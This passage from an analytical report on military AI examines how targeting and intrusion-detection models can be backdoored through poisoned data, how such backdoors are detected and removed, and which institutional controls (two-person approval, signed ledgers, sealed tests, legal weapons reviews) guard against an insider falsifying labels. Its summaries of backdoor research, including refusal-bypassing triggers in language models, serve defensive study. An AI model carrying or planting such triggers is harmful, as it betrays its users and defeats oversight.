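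Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor. They also say the most worrying backdoors would respond to the model's understanding of its situation, not to particular words as theirs do.

### When the poisoned data is still available

A force that trains its own models has an advantage over the defender Hughes and colleagues describe, because it still has the training data. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) use training data to look for backdoors in software that detects network intrusions. Several of the researchers work for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a poisoned dataset for others to train on, or bribes a company that labels data. The trigger is a particular value in the record of a network connection, which makes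 the software report hostile traffic as harmless.

One method runs the data through the trained network and calculates how much each part of a record contributed to the network's answer. It then groups records with similar patterns of contributions. Records that contain a trigger tend to form their own group, because the same feature contributes most in all of them. A person then examines that feature and decides whether it is a planted trigger, an accidental bias or a legitimate clue.

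Høyheim and colleagues report that the method detected the backdoor, and that they could remove it by deleting the connections it used without making the software worse at its normal work. The network was tiny, with about 10,500 weights. The method also needs enough poisoned records to form a group. In these experiments 1% of the training data was enough, but the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in a language model were a far smaller share of its training text.

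Removing a backdoor is much less certain to work in larger models. TrojAI's report calls complete removal an unsolved problem, since traces may remain after an apparent repair. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, components that relate words to one another, from their language models. This cut the success rate of backdoors designed to bypass refusals from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that changed a model's tone sometimes became stronger as the researchers removed more of the model. A force that finds a backdoor in a targeting model would probably be safer going back to an earlier version or training a new one from checked data.

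### From research models to fielded weapons

None of these studies tested a model from a fielded weapon. TrojAI's evaluators made their own models, as did Hughes and colleagues. Even the Norwegian researchers, whose subject is the closest to military use, worked with simulated attacks on a small company's network. Armed forces may have secretly tested their own weapons, but the published results can't show how well a detector would work on a fielded weapon.

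The results probably apply best to small image classifiers, such as those drones use to recognise vehicles, because TrojAI tested many similar models. They apply less well to the commercial language models on military networks, because TrojAI left out models with more than about seven billion parameters and didn't evaluate models that reason at length or operate other software.

Competition organisers can also give each team hundreds of clean and backdoored models to learn from. One of TrojAI's training sets contained 288 street-sign classifiers, 144 of them backdoored. A force that buys a targeting system may have only that one model, with no similar ones to learn from. Later TrojAI rounds moved closer to this situation, and some gave teams only one clean and one backdoored example. Most teams adapted their methods to work with less data.

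The organisers of a competition also know which models contain backdoors, so they can check a detector's results. A force that finds no backdoor in its own model can't tell whether the model is clean or the detector is poor. Høyheim and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that nobody can guarantee a model is free of backdoors.

A force could still measure its detector on its own kind of system. It could train 20 copies of its vehicle classifier, have a separate team plant a harmless backdoor in each, and see how many the detector finds among a larger number of clean copies. If it found all 20, the formula for missed triggers would give a limit on how often it fails. A detector that missed 14% of such backdoors would have only this chance of finding every one:

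(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 5%

The force could be about 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than 14%, but only for backdoors like the ones its own team had thought of planting.

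## Preventing manipulation through access rules, testing and law

The engineer who relabelled the relief lorries had permission to edit the files, and nobody else had to approve her changes. A check of the finished data might expose her months later. A force can also organise its work so that an engineer can't make such a change alone, or without leaving a record she can't erase.

### Two people for every change

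Under a two-person rule, one person proposes a change and another must approve it before it takes effect. Armed forces have long used such rules for nuclear weapons. For a targeting system, the rule would have to cover everything that can alter the target list, including the test data, the labelling instructions, the penalties used in training, the threshold and any standing instructions to a language model.

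The approver has to look at the images. If the engineer describes her change as "100 labels corrected" and he reads only the description, he will probably approve it. If the software shows him a sample of the images with the old and new labels side by side, he will see that flour lorries have been relabelled as military vehicles and can ask why.

She shouldn't be able to choose her approver either. Suppose 50 people can edit the data, and one of her colleagues is willing to help her. If the software picks one of the other 49 at random, her chance of getting him is about 2%. But if honest approvers merely reject the change, and she can resubmit it to a new random approver each time, her chance over 30 attempts is:

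1 − (48/49)³⁰ ≈ 46%

The software should therefore keep rejected changes on file and send a resubmitted one back to the same approver.

This rule stops an insider acting alone or an intruder who has stolen one person's password, but not a superior who can order both people to agree.

### Signed files and logs

Two-person approval fails if somebody can edit the files without the approver's knowledge. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends several ways to prevent this. The agency issued the guidance with the FBI, CISA (the US civilian cyber defence agency) and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Its intended readers include defence contractors and the owners of national security systems.

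One recommended tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single label in the file changes the code. A digital signature uses a secret key to tie a version of a file to a particular person. The guidance recommends signing the original dataset and having whoever revises it sign the new version.

It also recommends a ledger of changes that people can add to but not edit. In one common design, the code for each entry depends on the code before it:

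code₃ = hash(entry₃ + code₂)

Anyone who altered the second entry would change its code and every later one. The aim is that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". An administrator who controls the whole ledger could still alter an entry and recalculate the later codes. To prevent this, the force could send the latest code each day to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as a parliamentary auditor. The code doesn't reveal the labels, so the force could send it even when the data is secret.

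NSA also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data or model is free from known compromised data. A supplier can sign this honestly without checking carefully, or sign it knowing it is false. But a false certificate might give the buyer grounds to cancel the contract.

Signatures stop an intruder who alters stored files, or someone who swaps the model on its way from the supplier to the force, but not the engineer, who would sign her false labels with her own valid key. Her signature would still identify her to investigators, which might deter her if she expects somebody to read the log.

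### The Army's memo on its command network

The US Army found some of these controls missing from an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others, and said it had one working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

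On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, wrote in a memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story, any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and no log tracked what they did. The prototype also ran outside companies' applications that the Army hadn't assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

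Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the memo warned of insider threats as well as external attacks. Chiulli also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That is compatible with the memo's figures, which concerned other companies' applications. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, said the memo had helped the Army to rank and reduce the vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable defence of a prototype. The memo also shows that at least one internal reviewer was willing to criticise a favoured project plainly.

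By August 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications. Army officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, and that scanning continues afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in one application and quarantined it automatically. No outside tester has publicly confirmed these claims. The claims also mostly concern faulty or hostile code, and scans for such code would not detect a relabelled dataset or a lowered threshold. The officials' account doesn't include logs of what each user does, which matter more for catching an insider.

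### Rules that bind senior officials

If a minister can suspend the two-person rule, it binds only his subordinates. A force can require that nobody approves their own request, whatever their rank, and that suspending the rule takes two signatures and creates an entry in the ledger. But a minister who can dismiss both signatories will often get his way, so some limits have to come from people he can't dismiss.

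The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has both kinds of limit. The department first issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, under President Biden. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), certain weapons need a senior review in addition to the standard one. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research must approve such a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

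Congress has since passed a law requiring the secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. According to a summary in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the notice must describe the weapon and give the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. This makes a waiver harder to hide but doesn't prevent one. It also wouldn't reveal an official who ignored the directive without issuing a waiver.

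A law also lasts longer than a directive, which the department can rewrite. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. The update is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so the department may have changed the approval rules of 2023.

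According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth's earlier order on "any lawful use" implied that the department would reassess its previous restraints. Revising the directive every year could also improve it. CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Rules written that way could cover software such as Maven, which only recommends targets.

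Outsiders can't easily judge how well the directive has worked. As DefenseScoop (2026) noted in June, the department has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

### Tests the developer never sees

The engineer also corrupted the test labels, so the force needs a sealed test set labelled by people she has no contact with. The force should give her team only the final score.

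Such a test can be fairly small if the change is large. In the version of the invented district with 500 relief lorries among its 10,000 vehicles, an honest classifier would wrongly flag about six civilian vehicles in a random sealed test of 400, and the manipulated classifier about 24. With only 100 relief lorries, the manipulated classifier would wrongly flag about nine vehicles, and an honest one would flag at least that many by chance in roughly one test in nine. Testers can solve this by deliberately including more of the vehicles that it would be worst to misclassify. Aid workers and people who know the district could help to choose them.

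Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report, that states can't simply accept a supplier's assurances about reliability or fairness and need their own technical experts or trusted outside evaluators. In November 2025, Britain's defence ministry began a pilot called the AI Model Arena. The system, built with the British company Advai, compares models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

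The buyer must also write the test into the contract. Goussac and Boulanin recommend telling suppliers in advance which error rates are acceptable, what documents they must provide and how the state will test the product. If the supplier sells AI as a service and updates it through the cloud, the contract must also require a new sealed test for each update.

A sealed test stops a data team or supplier that corrupts its own labels, but not the person who decides what counts as a target in the test. It will probably also miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test images.

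### Who the testers answer to

A tester whose next promotion depends on the programme manager has a reason to be lenient. In 1983 Congress created what is now the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, partly so that the armed services wouldn't be the only judges of their own weapons. The director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress, and has a representative on the working group for Directive 3000.09.

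In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The department may have changed the office's staffing since then, but the order shows that the secretary can decide how many testers the office employs. The office can stop a service or a programme manager from hiding poor results, but it has much less power over the secretary.

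Britain has put some of its oversight of military AI inside its military commands. Each command has named a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who checks that it has the right processes to follow the Ministry of Defence's principles. Working inside the command puts the officer close enough to notice a strange request, but the officer may report to the commander who made it.

The controls also need testing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which intelligence agencies attack AI developers' infrastructure, and private security companies try to poison frontier models. A military could run a smaller test by asking a trusted engineer to relabel a harmless category, such as tractors, and seeing whether anyone objects.

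### Buying from more than one supplier

The force can check the first supplier's classifier by running another company's on a sample of the same images. If the engineer's classifier flags 90 relief lorries and the other flags two, somebody will ask about the difference. But if both companies bought their labels from the same contractor, both classifiers will flag about 90 and the comparison won't reveal the problem.

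Until recently, the Army was testing Anduril's version of NGC2 with one division and Lockheed Martin's with another. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer and Lockheed to help implement Anduril's product, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The choice was part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. A single data layer is presumably easier to run, but the applications, which many companies still supply, may now all depend on data that passes through one company's software.

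Ukraine, by contrast, lets military units choose for themselves from more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones, on its state-run Brave1 marketplace. This would make it harder for a manipulated product to spread through the whole army, but few units have the means to test what they buy. Goussac and Boulanin write that products must reportedly pass a legal and ethical review, though few details of it are public.

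Using several suppliers helps protect against dishonesty by one company or its employees, but not against an official who gives every company the same bad definition of a target.

### Staff who report what they see

Annotators may be the only people besides the engineer who see the instruction to label relief lorries as military. Suppose 20 of them read it. If each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is:

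1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If fear of losing their jobs lowers each person's chance of reporting to 1%, the chance that anyone reports falls to about 18%. So a force needs to protect people who report and have someone outside their line of management who is cleared to examine the files.

US law forbids retaliation against service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, and another statute protects many employees of defence contractors. These protections are less useful to an annotator who works for a subcontractor abroad, or who isn't sure which office they may lawfully tell about a secret project.

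The officials who receive reports also need protection. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate them. In a speech that September, Hegseth announced changes to the complaints system and promised "no more anonymous complaints." He argued that frivolous complaints were ruining good commanders' careers. That can happen, but reporting is much riskier for an annotator who has to give her name.

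Protected reporting is one of the few safeguards that can work against senior officials, because such officials usually need junior people to carry out their plans. It doesn't stop someone who works alone, or whose helpers never learn the purpose of the changes they make.

### What a weapons review can find

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The party must do this while it studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, means or method. The United States isn't a party to the protocol but has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

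A lawyer who reads the labelling instructions could find that they define firefighters as members of an armed group. He could also notice that nobody had tested the system in the region where the force plans to use it, or that the supplier had reported precision but not how many civilian vehicles the system flags. He would need the results of a sealed test or an independent check of the labels to find the engineer's false labels, because a report that gives a precision of 96.2% wouldn't reveal them. Goussac and Boulanin suggest that contracts should require suppliers to share the documents needed for a robust review.

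Because the article refers to "some" circumstances, a reviewer can approve a system with conditions, such as allowing a classifier only in open desert and only with a threshold of at least 0.80. Anyone who later lowered the threshold to 0.55 would be using a weapon that the state hadn't approved, and an investigator could establish that without proving a motive.

The protocol doesn't define "weapons, means and methods of warfare", so a state can argue that software that only recommends targets is none of these. Maven might need no review in a state that accepted this argument, even though the system helps choose thousands of targets.

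### When retraining should lead to a new review

The protocol doesn't define "new" either. Goussac and Boulanin point out that this is a particular problem for AI, because developers keep changing it. A 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross says states should review a weapon again if they modify it. But if every retraining required a full legal review, a force that updates its models weekly would probably stop updating them or stop reviewing them properly.

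A force could instead decide in advance which changes require a new review. These should include adding a class of target, changing the definition of an existing one, moving the system to a different kind of terrain and replacing the underlying model, as well as any update that raises the error rate on a sealed test by more than a fixed amount.

The change that triggers a new legal review has to be measured from the version the lawyers last reviewed. Suppose the force requires a new review if an update raises the share of civilian vehicles flagged by more than 0.5 percentage points, and each update raises it by 0.4. If each update were compared only with the one before it, none would trigger a review, even though two updates together would raise the share by 0.8 points.

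| | Civilian vehicles flagged | Precision | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the last review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed version | 140 (2.0%) | 95.3% | – | – |
| After two updates | 196 (2.8%) | 93.6% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| After ten updates | 420 (6.0%) | 87.2% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

If the force compares each version with the previous one, no update leads to a review, and the classifier ends up flagging three times as many civilian vehicles. Comparing each version with the reviewed one would lead to a review at the second update. The engineer could exploit the weaker rule, but honest developers could produce the same result without noticing.

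NSA likewise says developers need to verify and validate a model each time they introduce new data or user feedback. The force also has to monitor the system in use between reviews, because conditions can change even when the model doesn't.

### Why a state reviews its own system

Under Article 36, the state that wants the weapon also decides whether it is lawful. The article doesn't require the state to publish its findings or let anyone else examine the weapon. If a defence minister has asked for a classifier that labels relief lorries as military, the lawyers who review it probably work for his ministry.

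Some of those lawyers would refuse to approve it, but the minister may be able to replace them. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the US Army and Air Force, saying that he didn't want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Nothing suggests that a weapons review prompted the dismissals, but they may make lawyers who do these reviews more reluctant to give unwelcome advice.

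A review is most useful against manipulation by people below the minister, such as a supplier, a data team or a commander who wants a longer target list. Their government usually doesn't want to kill aid workers and would want to know about the fault. Even when the government is responsible, a review leaves dated documents that a later government or a court might obtain. An ally that buys the same system must also review it if it is a party to the protocol, using lawyers who don't work for the minister who asked for the change.

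### What the international commitments cover

Like the Pentagon's "equitable" principle, the non-binding commitments that states have made on military AI mostly cover only unintended bias. Nearly all the frameworks that Goussac and Boulanin compared call for deliberate steps to minimise it, but they don't specify which kinds of bias they mean. The US-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy also covers only unintended bias.

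The declaration's provisions on data are more useful. They call on states to develop military AI with data sources, design procedures and documentation that the relevant defence personnel can audit. An auditor with that access could find the engineer's labels. But the auditors work for the same state, so the provisions wouldn't stop a government that had ordered the change and chose auditors who would keep quiet.

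The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, produced a Blueprint for Action in 2024. Agreement has been harder to reach since. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, only 35 of 80 states signed the final recommendations, which asked governments to assess the risks of military AI in more detail, according to heise's *Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War*.

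Talks on autonomous weapons have continued for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Nine states, including Austria, Canada, Germany and Mexico, have jointly warned that systems based on data reproduce existing inequalities, and Britain has raised the problem of skewed datasets. But in 2025 SIPRI found that the talks' outcome documents didn't reflect the issue of bias.

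The expert group in these talks had to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a provision on training data. Even a strong agreement would apply to autonomous weapons but probably not to decision support systems.

Drafters could fix part of the wording by writing "intended or unintended bias", which would make it clear that a state breaks its commitment when it skews a system on purpose. The change wouldn't help anyone detect this, because none of these commitments gives outside inspectors access to training data, and a state could load a different model after the inspectors left.

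### Speed, secrecy and cost

Commanders have good reason to fear delay. Goussac and Boulanin note that in Ukraine an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy develops countermeasures. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure their product timelines in weeks or months. If a classifier can't recognise a new enemy vehicle, soldiers could die while an update awaits approval.

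Most of these safeguards can fit such a schedule if developers build them in early. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested NGC2, told Axios that waiting to run security scans until the whole system was finished "would take forever", so Army teams scan software as they add it. A sealed test that takes two days also fits into an update cycle of several weeks.

Controls that get in the way during combat are a bigger problem. Ellis said an early version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders got the suppliers to redesign it so that soldiers log in once. Otherwise, soldiers might have started sharing one open account, and the logs would no longer have shown who did what.

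A commander under attack may also need to change a threshold before he can find an approver. The force could let him make the change alone, with an immediate alert to the approver, and restore the old setting after 12 hours. Changes that shorten the target list should follow the same rules, even if they seem unlikely to hurt civilians, because an enemy agent could use an exemption to make the drones ignore his side's tanks.

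Secrecy is a stronger objection to outside testers. An enemy who obtained a sealed test set would learn what the system can recognise, and every extra person who sees it could leak it. A force can limit the risk by using a few cleared testers who don't work for the programme. It can also deposit the daily codes from its ledger with an outside auditor, who learns nothing about the labels from them. If a court later obtained the data, it could recalculate the codes to check whether the force had altered the files since the deposit.

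The costs look modest. If a data team makes 200 changes a week and each approval takes 15 minutes, approvals take 50 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job. If two people each label 20,000 test images at 30 seconds an image, the work takes about 333 hours. By comparison, the Army has requested $4 billion to continue testing and building NGC2 in the 2027 fiscal year. Finding annotators who have security clearances and can tell military vehicles apart may be harder than funding the work.

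A state fighting for its survival may still decide to test less. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it doesn't intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence, because the country needs to innovate quickly. The need for speed is a stronger argument against long reviews than against signatures and logs, which software can create automatically.
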